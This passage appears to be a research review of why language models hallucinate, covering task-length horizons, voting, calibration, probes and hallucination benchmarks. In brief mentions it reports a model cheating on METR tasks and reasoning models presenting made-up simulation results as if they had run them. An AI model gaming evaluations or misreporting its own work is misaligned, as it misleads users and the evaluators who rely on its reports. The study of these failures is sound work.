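New models still succeed less often as tasks get longer, but the drop comes at much greater lengths. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives estimates for two Claude models released two and a half months apart. METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes both the trend and the difficulty of measuring it. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account of the results.

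| Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | Ord |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | Faisal |

The same account gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about fortyfold in under two years. On Ord's original model, the risk per minute of human work fell to a fortieth. This is consistent with LeCun's algebra, in which halving the error rate doubles the length a model can handle. Developers have in effect halved the error rate more than five times, so "not fixable" is hard to defend as a practical conclusion.

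The exact horizons are uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test then had few very long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June 2026. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR endorsed neither number. The trend is less uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

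These horizons were measured on agents that can run code and read error messages, so they reflect how well the agents fix mistakes as well as how often they avoid them. In the records of failed runs for the 2025 paper, METR's researchers noticed that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than a GPT-4 model from late 2023, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. The networks inside these agents still generate text autoregressively, and nobody has replaced their training with the world-model learning LeCun proposes, though he could say that the agents are no longer pure language models.

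### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested repair much more directly. The experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Reasoning models that tried to write out whole solutions had become unreliable beyond five or six disks, which need only 31 or 63 moves.

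The researchers gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The calls included none of the earlier text, so errors in that text could not make the model more likely to make new ones.

For every move, the program sampled several answers and accepted one once it was *k* votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability *p* and there is one rival, the right one wins with probability

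1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.999 and a lead of three votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is then about 99.9%. Without voting, it would be less than one in 10⁴⁵⁰. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task requires just a few more votes per step.

The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move, though one move took 18 rounds of voting. Voting works only if the samples don't keep making the same mistake, and in a trial on 10,000 moves the researchers found no move that the model got wrong in two independent runs. They also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

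Sinha and colleagues had tried majority voting on whole answers and gained little. Meyerson and colleagues explain that the size of the step being voted on matters because two samples of a long answer rarely agree in every detail. The computation needed for voting therefore rises exponentially with the number of decisions in each sample.

The experiment refutes the idea that a system built from autoregressive models must fail on long tasks. It is much less encouraging about factual accuracy. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the model was right about nearly every move. Voting only makes the model's most likely answer more likely to be chosen. If a model gives a popular misconception 60% of the time and the truth 40%, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the truth's chance of being chosen from 40% to 23%. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Each date would have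 received one vote, and the program would have kept sampling until one gained the required lead by chance.

A verifier, such as the proof checker that Miranda suggested in May 2026, avoids this problem by checking an answer against a rule instead of against other samples. A researcher would measure how much it helps by recording how success changes with length and comparing three explanations: LeCun's exponential, a success rate that does not depend on length, and a process that can leave the correct path and return to it. Miranda reports no measurements. Zhao's proof suggests that success rates by length would not be enough to tell which explanation is right, since a mixture of easy and hard theorems could produce a slowly falling curve even if the process never returned to the correct path. The test would need repeated attempts at the same theorems.

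In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that intermittent checks can slow the growth of errors, but that how well they work depends on whether a checker can judge each stretch of text from the text near it. This is mostly possible for computer code but harder for a poem, because its rhymes and metaphors connect distant lines.

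### False claims in long answers

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how the rate of false claims changes over a long factual answer. It split answers from eleven open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), into separate claims and checked each one. It then estimated how often claims were false at the start of an answer and how much that rate rose by the end.

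On one set of questions, the smallest Qwen3 model's share of false claims rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end, a relative increase of 14%. The largest model's share rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable holds only for the relative increase, since the largest model was still far more accurate at the end of an answer. LeCun can cite the rise itself, because a fixed chance of error per claim would have kept the rate level.

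False claims also tended to follow one another. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a claim was false 29% of the time after a true claim and about 50% after a false one. In the smallest model, the figures were 74% and 80%. Difficult topics could produce this pattern without any snowballing, so Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both true and false claims. The effect remained. This only partly controls for difficulty, because one answer can cover both a well-known career and an obscure childhood.

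An intervention gives stronger evidence. While a model wrote, a stronger model computed its own probabilities for the same tokens. When the two disagreed sharply, a program lowered the probability of the tokens on which their disagreement was most unusual, but kept the average disagreement the same. This removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. When the program acted only between a false claim and the next claim, it prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims, so something in that interval helps carry the error forward. However, some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

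### How a probe reads a network

LeCun's claim about world models concerns what is inside the network. Researchers usually examine this with a probe, a small program that tries to read a particular fact from the network's internal numbers. A well-known early experiment used Othello, a board game in which players place and flip black and white discs. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves and found that probes could recover the positions of the discs on the board.

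To build such a probe, a researcher runs many games through the network and, after each move, saves the network's internal numbers and whether one square is empty, black or white. For each of these three states, a simple probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The researcher adjusts the weights on some of the games and tests the probe on the others. If the probe does much better than guessing, the network's internal numbers contain the state of that square.

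The probe should be simple, because the list of moves determines the board, and a powerful enough probe could compute the position by itself, even from a network that had learned nothing. One way to check for this is to run the same probe on an untrained network.

A probe's success does not show that the network uses the information. Suppose one internal number records whether a square holds a black disc, but the part of the network that chooses the next move gives that number a weight of zero. A probe could read the square perfectly, yet the number would have no effect on any move. To test whether the network uses the number, the researcher has to change it as if the disc were white and see whether the predicted moves change to suit the altered board.

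Zhang's experiment shows a similar gap between holding information and using it. GPT-4 could state that 13 does not divide 9677, but it didn't use that fact when justifying a wrong answer. So even if a probe found a correct fact inside a model, the model could still state something false. Probes can also look for signs of truth or confidence, which matter more to Bengio's case.

### Good predictions without a coherent model

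In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested world models by what those models allow a system to do. They studied games, logic puzzles and navigation, in which the true world is a finite set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. On a street map, the states are the corners and the rules determine where each turn leads.

Their measures draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, by which two sequences lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. A system with a coherent map should therefore accept the same onward directions after any two routes to the same corner. It should also distinguish between corners that differ in where a driver can go next.

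The models did well on existing tests of world models but much worse on these measures. Predicting one valid turn is an easy test, because a model that confuses two corners can still predict a valid left turn if both corners allow one. The confusion shows up only several turns later. Vafa and colleagues also found that the models could fail when the task changed slightly. A system that has mainly learned which directions tend to follow one another may not be able to plan around a closed road the way someone who knows the city can.

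Vafa's next study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), did the same for physics. The researchers trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it predicted new paths accurately. They then trained it a little further on a few examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. They reasoned that a model extends a few examples according to what it has already learned, so if this one had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have picked up the forces easily and applied them correctly elsewhere.

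The model could predict where a planet would go, as Kepler could, but it had not learned the mechanism that Newton found. The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the model's force predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, but the formula they recovered was nonsensical.

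*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the network did not learn the forces, even though it was trained on 20 billion tokens. According to the paper's subtitle, inductive biases guide the world models that transformers learn. These biases are built-in preferences for some explanations over others, and developers can change them. The network's failure is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee a correct world model. But the network was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so its failure is weak evidence about what a 2026 frontier model has learned.

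These results matter most for hallucination when a question differs from the training examples. A model with an incoherent map could describe a turn onto a street that doesn't exist in the same confident tone as a correct direction, an error that fits LeCun's diagnosis well.

The results fit Bengio and Hu's 2023 warning about overcomplicated world models. If the single predictor in Bengio's current plan learned planetary motion as badly as Vafa's model did, it could assign a high probability to a false statement about the forces.

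## Experiments on what models know and whether they say so

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. It may have had no estimate of how likely each date was to be right, or it may have had a sound estimate that it didn't include in its answers. If models lack calibrated beliefs, they need the kind of training Bengio proposes. If they have such beliefs but don't express them, developers could look for ways to elicit them from existing models.

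### Calibration before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They gave base models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and took the probability a model assigned to each letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. They were even well calibrated on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, as long as they could see the options before choosing.

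Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. To choose it correctly, a model must judge that all the other answers are wrong, rather than only compare them with each other. That is closer to what a model must do before it can sensibly decline to give a birthday.

Kadavath and colleagues also had models answer open questions and then judge whether their own answers were true. Without examples, the models were poorly calibrated and gave most of their answers a probability near 50%. With 20 examples, they were reasonably calibrated, and the answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the same question also helped, mainly when the answers were short. These results fit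 Zhang's later finding that GPT-4 could reject many of its own false claims in a separate conversation.

In a third experiment, they trained an extra output to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. If 20 of 30 sampled answers to a trivia question were right, the target was two-thirds. On new trivia questions, the predictions were very well calibrated. Given one question the model usually got right and one it usually got wrong, the extra output scored the first higher 86% of the time (chance is 50%). On a story-completion task, the figure was only 61%. On unfamiliar tasks, the predictions were mostly too low.

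The extra output might have learned how hard a question is in general, rather than whether this model knows the answer. A test of this compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own success only slightly better than the other's.

The best-known evidence that post-training does damage is GPT-4's loss of calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the 2023 announcement of that model, reports the loss but also reports that post-training made the model much better on TruthfulQA, where the base model had only slightly outperformed GPT-3.5. A model can therefore state fewer falsehoods after post-training even though its confidence has become a less reliable guide to which of its answers are right.

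Kadavath's team found that models trained by reinforcement learning from human ratings looked badly miscalibrated, but that changing one setting, the temperature, largely fixed this on three tests. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At the team's setting of 2.5, a choice between two options at 97% and 3% becomes 80% and 20%. If one number can restore calibration on several tests, the training must have mainly exaggerated the model's relative confidence in different answers, leaving it largely intact. The team warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could repair.

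### Calibration over meanings

Users rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. To measure a model's confidence in its answer to an open question, a researcher has to combine the probabilities of all the wordings of that answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, did this by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy, so that among questions with 70% confidence, for example, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

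A model with no information about Kalai's birthday would scatter its 50 answers over the year. The most common date would typically appear twice, giving a confidence of 4%. Fifty samples are too few to measure the correct confidence of 0.3%, but 4% is still low enough to warn a user.

In more than 650 experiments, the researchers tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia, difficult factual questions and mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, because although they answered fewer questions correctly, their answers were correspondingly more varied.

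Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. To find out which part of post-training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than a third that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that imitating example answers harms calibration less than training on preferences does.

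The proposed explanation uses the same idea as Kalai's argument that pretraining pushes δ toward zero. Suppose that on a certain set of questions a base model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer, which is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that 70% to 60% would reduce the average loss by

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

Pretraining should make such an easy improvement. Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining, but preference training does not, so it need not preserve calibration.

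To make the adjustment, the network must in effect predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues proved parts of this account and tested the rest by training a small add-on to predict that distribution from the question. The model tended to be better calibrated when the add-on's predictions were more accurate.

The account implies that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration, since a model often can't tell what answer a long calculation will reach. Reasoning did break calibration in the mathematics tests, though base models became underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but only slightly more common than the next. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

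Ordinary pretraining, then, produces calibrated uncertainty in base models when they answer directly. This is evidence against the claim that imitation leaves a model with no calibrated belief. It still supports Bengio's complaint about what the user sees, because a single answer doesn't show the model's uncertainty and sampling 50 answers takes much more compute. The theory also excludes questions like those in TruthfulQA. If most writers share a misconception, a model's samples will agree on it, and their agreement measures how popular the claim is.

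### Reading truth from internal numbers

Researchers have also looked for belief inside the network, where it might remain intact even if post-training distorts the output. A simple truth probe averages the network's internal numbers over many true statements, does the same for false ones and subtracts one average from the other. The difference defines a direction, and the probe judges a new statement by how far its internal numbers lie along that direction.

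Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that most such probes rest on mistaken assumptions. A probe with a single axis from false to true cannot represent a statement the model knows nothing about. Researchers also label the probe's training statements as true or false according to the facts, although the model may have learned something different or never have read about the subject. A score of 0.5 could then mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe works badly. Most probes also read only the last token, often a full stop, on the assumption that the model's judgement of the statement is encoded there. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the word that makes the statement possible to judge is "Latvia".

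Their own probe examines every token and sorts statements into true, false and neither. Statements in the third group use invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 open models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

The older probes often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false. They also transferred poorly between subjects, and in some settings did worse than asking the model. The new probe was more accurate and transferred better. It showed that truth and falsehood lie along different directions that are not exact opposites, and that "neither" has its own signal.

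Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then tested whether the network uses the truth direction. They stopped a statement just before the word that would make it true or false, shifted the internal numbers along that direction, and measured whether the correct ending gained more probability than a random ending of the same length. The extra effect was 0.44 standard deviations for their probe and 0.16 for the simple probe based on averages. Another older probe reached 0.41 despite transferring badly, so a direction can influence a model's output without reliably indicating what is true.

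A model would need a signal for "neither" to detect that it has no record of a birthday. But an invented city is an easy case, because the name is unfamiliar. Adam Kalai's name appears on published papers, and a network could recognise it without having his date of birth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements are stand-ins and that researchers still need to test the probe on real gaps in a model's knowledge.

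Documents supplied by a user also change these internal signals. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) found that, in four models, adding context generally pushed the representations of true and false statements further apart. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the representations more than context that agreed with it. If a biography gives a different birthday from the one a model has learned, the conflict therefore probably shows up in the model's representations in some form, but the measurements don't show which date the model would give.

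### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

Anthropic's 2025 study of the circuits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku links an internal signal of this kind to whether the model answers. The researchers broke the network's activity into features, which are patterns of internal numbers that respond to something recognisable, such as a famous person. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarises the study as finding that features for known entities suppress a default refusal to answer.

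When someone asks a model about a person, the response "I don't know" is active from the start. If the name is familiar, known-entity features inhibit that response, so the model can answer. Otherwise, the model declines.

The circuit misfires when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the network lacks the requested fact. The model must still produce a next token, so it produces a plausible one. Anthropic's researchers suggested that these misfires often cause hallucinations. This would explain the birthday error well if DeepSeek-V3 has the same mechanism, since training data can easily include a computer scientist's name on many papers but not his date of birth.

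*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) found a similar mechanism in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The study used sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features responded to entities the model could recall facts about, and others to entities it couldn't. Strengthening the second group could make the model refuse questions about people it could recall facts about, while strengthening the first could make it invent details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Other features seemed to represent uncertainty and predicted wrong answers.

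These interventions are better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because changing the signal changed the model's output. But the signal mainly reflects familiarity. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports an Arabic test in which the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai and steering the entity features still worked, so the mechanism can operate even when the model has the fact wrong.

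Models of this kind have some information about the limits of their knowledge, and it affects whether they answer. But this information is too coarse, which counts against the idea that the models have perfect beliefs and only fail to express doubt. Bengio wants a probability for each claim, while recognising a name gives at most a rough idea of whether the model is likely to have any information about that person.

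### Answers a model can recognise but not produce

A model may also fail to say something it knows. To measure this, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) paired correct answers with incorrect ones and defined knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. Two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a method that ranks five of them properly scores 83%.

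They compared scores based on the model's output with a score based on its internal numbers. The output scores used either the probability of generating an answer or the probability of calling it true when asked. The internal score came from a simple classifier trained on about 2,000 other questions. If the internal score ranks answers better than every output score, the model has hidden knowledge.

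The test used about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In all three models, the internal score measured more knowledge than any output score did. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A 40% gap would be, for example, the difference between ranking 60% and 84% of pairs correctly.

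For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list. In 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it. A calibration test based on samples would miss this knowledge, because an answer that never appears has a measured confidence of zero.

Choosing the sampled answer with the best internal score improved accuracy by 12% relative to the model's usual answer. Gekhman and colleagues estimate a further 40% gain if the models generated the correct answers that the classifier could already recognise. This failure of generation fits LeCun's account better than Bengio's, and a system that searched a wider range of candidate answers might achieve some of that gain.

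Unlike the output scores, the classifier was trained on labelled answers to the same kinds of question, which could explain some of the gap. The study also measures ranking, and a correct ranking does not supply a posterior probability. If a classifier ranks the right spouse first out of 1,000 candidates, a user still doesn't know whether to believe the answer with 30% confidence or 90%.

Even asking a model directly whether it knows something can give a misleading result. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal. When the researchers put "Do you know the answer?" before the same question, the model said it didn't know. In another example, the model admitted it didn't know when given the question alone, but invented a detailed answer when the researchers added "Do you know the answer?" These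 selected examples show that a model's statement about what it knows can be wrong, like any other output, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Teaching a model facts it does not know

Schulman argued that fine-tuning on answers a model does not know teaches it to guess. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a closely related claim on the base version of PaLM 2-S, a Google model. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of examples, taking its most likely answer and 16 sampled ones each time. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classified the fact as unknown.

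They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If they stopped training when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and these had almost no effect on its test accuracy. After 50 passes it had memorised the whole training set, and the unknown facts lowered its test accuracy substantially.

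A simple equation describes the relationship:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Accuracy is in percent, *k* is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and *u* is the same for unknown facts. If half of the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. Its score should fall to about 36.4% once it has also learned the unknown half.

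The damage extended to facts the model had known well. The researchers trained one version only on unknown facts and tested it on questions for which the base model's most likely answer had always been correct.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on well-known facts, stopping early | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts only | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Unknown facts only | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Long training did no harm when the model already knew the facts, so the content of the examples must have caused most of the drop. Goldberg had suggested that a model might simply memorise unknown answers without harm, but in this experiment the harm appeared as the model memorised them.

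The result differs somewhat from Schulman's prediction. He expected models to guess when they lacked an answer, while Gekhman and colleagues found that models gave wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. Because the study measured hallucination only by accuracy, the results don't show whether the model lost the facts or became worse at retrieving them.

Work by Kang and colleagues in 2024 comes closer to Schulman's claim. According to the summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a fine-tuned model responds to unknown questions by imitating the responses paired with unknown examples in its fine-tuning data. If those responses were confident answers, the model will answer confidently. Pairing unknown examples with "I don't know" should therefore teach it to abstain, if developers can identify what the model doesn't know.

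*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* describes a 2025 finding that learning a new fact raises the probability of its answer in unrelated contexts. For example, a model fine-tuned on the fact that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County might become more likely to name Hubbard County when asked about other places. This may be one reason why memorising unknown facts interferes with known ones.

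These experiments support Bengio's diagnosis, because training a model on what an expert knew can make it assert things that its own knowledge doesn't justify. But stopping training early prevents most of this effect. The effect also can't explain why calibrated base models become overconfident under preference training, which is a separate problem.

### Tests of Bayesian updating

A model could be well calibrated on trivia and still handle new evidence badly. Bayes' rule gives the amount each new piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose a protein is equally likely to belong to class A or class B, and a test is positive for 90% of class A and 30% of class B. After one positive result, the probability of class A should be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. After a second, independent positive result, it should be 90%.

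*Language models* (Misra, 2025) reports that in controlled settings, the uncertainty of small transformers trained for such problems, measured as entropy, was within 0.1 bits of the correct value. This supports Bengio's claim that the architecture can stay the same. General-purpose language models have done less well. For example, earlier studies found that they weighted evidence differently depending on where it appeared in the prompt, although the order of independent results makes no difference under Bayes' rule.

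Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, began with a more basic requirement, that probabilities be consistent with each other. A film cannot be more likely to get a rating of at least 95% than one of at least 90%, and if exactly one of two outcomes must happen, their probabilities must add up to 100%. If someone gives them 60% and 50%, a bookmaker can sell that person a bet on each outcome that pays $1 if it happens, collecting $1.10 in total and paying out only $1.

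When the researchers asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, most models' answers broke such rules in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked for all the probabilities in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B's in one out of 30. So a user who asks related questions in separate conversations can't assume that the answers come from one consistent set of beliefs. These results support Bengio's case for a predictor whose probabilities don't depend on the conversation.

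The updating test used an invented world of eight protein classes and six possible experiments, and the prompt contained all the probabilities needed to calculate the answer. Models that answered without reasoning often picked the most likely class but gave it far too much or too little probability, and weaker models did no better than guessing. After six experiments, they put over 30 percentage points less probability on the correct class than an ideal Bayesian reasoner that chose its own experiments.

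With reasoning switched on, newer models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner. They also improved in a game of twenty questions about animals, where the researchers checked each model's conclusions against its own judgements of how well each answer fitted each animal. So these models can update on evidence, but they need to write out the steps, which they generate one token at a time. This is some evidence against LeCun's view that such models can't become reliable, and it fits Bengio's plan to include slow reasoning in a single predictor.

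The protein test reveals little about how models answer questions about birthdays, because the models did not have to judge how strong the evidence was. A model asked for Kalai's birthday has to get those probabilities from its training, and good arithmetic will not help if they are wrong.

Filbry and colleagues also built a harder version, in which the likelihoods had no exact formula and required a computer simulation. Reasoning models recognised this without a hint. They couldn't run a simulation, but some reported made-up results as if they had. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right posterior. Without that tool, the useful response would have been to say that it couldn't do the calculation, which it had already worked out in its reasoning.

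## Hallucination rates measured from 2023 to late 2026

GPT-5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, gets 0.8% of its claims wrong, according to figures Aigazine took from OpenAI. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a hallucination rate of 94%, as Shrimpton (2026) notes in *Bigger models are not the way*. These rates can't be compared directly, because the first is calculated over all the claims in answers to everyday prompts and the second only over hard questions the model failed to answer correctly.

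Trends can therefore be measured only within a single type of test. Even then, the rate can fall because models know more, abstain more or now look things up. Which of these happened matters for both diagnoses. LeCun expects training to fix only the kinds of question it covers, while Bengio expects a model trained to imitate to keep guessing about whatever it doesn't know.

### Summaries of a supplied document

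Vectara runs a leaderboard for which models summarise documents and a program checks each summary for statements the document doesn't support. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail this check. In July 2026 it was 7% for GPT 5.4, 5% for a model from Mistral and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, as Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*.

A summary fails if it contains even one unsupported statement, so the failure rate depends on how much a model writes. If a summary makes ten statements and errors are independent, a 7% failure rate corresponds to an error rate of about 0.7% per statement. A summary also fails if the model adds a true fact from memory, because the test checks the summary only against the document.

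Neither missing facts nor imitation explains errors of this kind well, so LeCun's diagnosis has the fewest rivals here. But the order of the three models doesn't fit it very well. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older, cheaper model than GPT 5.4, and one would expect the newer model to represent what a document describes at least as well. Perhaps GPT 5.4 writes fuller summaries or adds more of its own knowledge, but the rates alone don't show whether it does.

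### Short questions answered from memory

SimpleQA, a test from OpenAI, consists of short factual questions with one right answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. An addendum to the GPT-5 system card (OpenAI's report on its tests of the model) gives results for two versions of GPT-5. The version of 15 August 2025 answered 46% of the questions correctly and 49% wrongly, and gave no definite answer to the other 5%. The version of 3 October answered 44% correctly and 52% wrongly, and gave no definite answer to 4%.

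In the original card, OpenAI reported significant advances in reducing hallucinations. But on these questions the model was wrong more often than right and almost never abstained, and seven weeks of updates made it slightly worse.

AA-Omniscience uses a different denominator. The testing company Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025 with questions from six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences with engineering and mathematics. On its page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company defines the measure as

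hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

The hallucination rate can mislead when read by itself, because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in the paper that introduced *AA-Omniscience*, report that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22 of every 100 questions, which is 26% of the 84 it did not answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1, a far larger model, answered 68% correctly in autumn 2026 and had a net score (correct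 minus wrong answers) of 46, so it also gave 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate was 69%, however, because there were only 32 questions it did not answer correctly.

The same arithmetic gives a full breakdown for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest net score on that page (54) and a hallucination rate of 11%.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Share of definite answers that are right |
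|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 93% |

(Rounding accounts for the extra question in the last row.) Haiku and Fable 5.1 give the same number of wrong answers, but Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is nearly three times as high, even though it answers four times as many questions correctly. If Fable 5.1 correctly answered five of the ten questions it now leaves unanswered, and nothing else changed, its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 81%. The last column is more useful to a user who has just received an answer.

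Haiku's results come from the original test, and the other two models' results come from version 1.1. For that version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, replaced others and corrected ambiguous ones. Net scores fell by two points on average, too little to affect the comparison.

Press reports often omit what a hallucination rate is a percentage of. Voss writes that Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time on factual questions. Artificial Analysis' own page gives 4% for another model, Gemini 4 Argon, and 11% for Carbon at its high setting, and neither figure is a share of all the questions.

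### Gains from knowledge and gains from abstention

The number of wrong answers is the number of questions a model fails to answer correctly multiplied by its hallucination rate, so one can separate the effect of missing fewer questions from the effect of a lower hallucination rate. The table below compares the paper's figures from the launch with Artificial Analysis' figures from May 2026, which CodingFleet compiled.

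| Model | Date | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | about 47% | 36% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | 55% | 50% | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37 |

On this test, wrong answers fell from 49 to 37 per 100 questions over the six months from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, while the hallucination rate rose. If GPT-5.5 had kept GPT-5's rate of 81% on the 43 questions it did not answer correctly, it would have given 35 wrong answers. The improvement therefore came entirely from greater knowledge, which removed about 14 or 15 wrong answers, while a greater tendency to guess added two.

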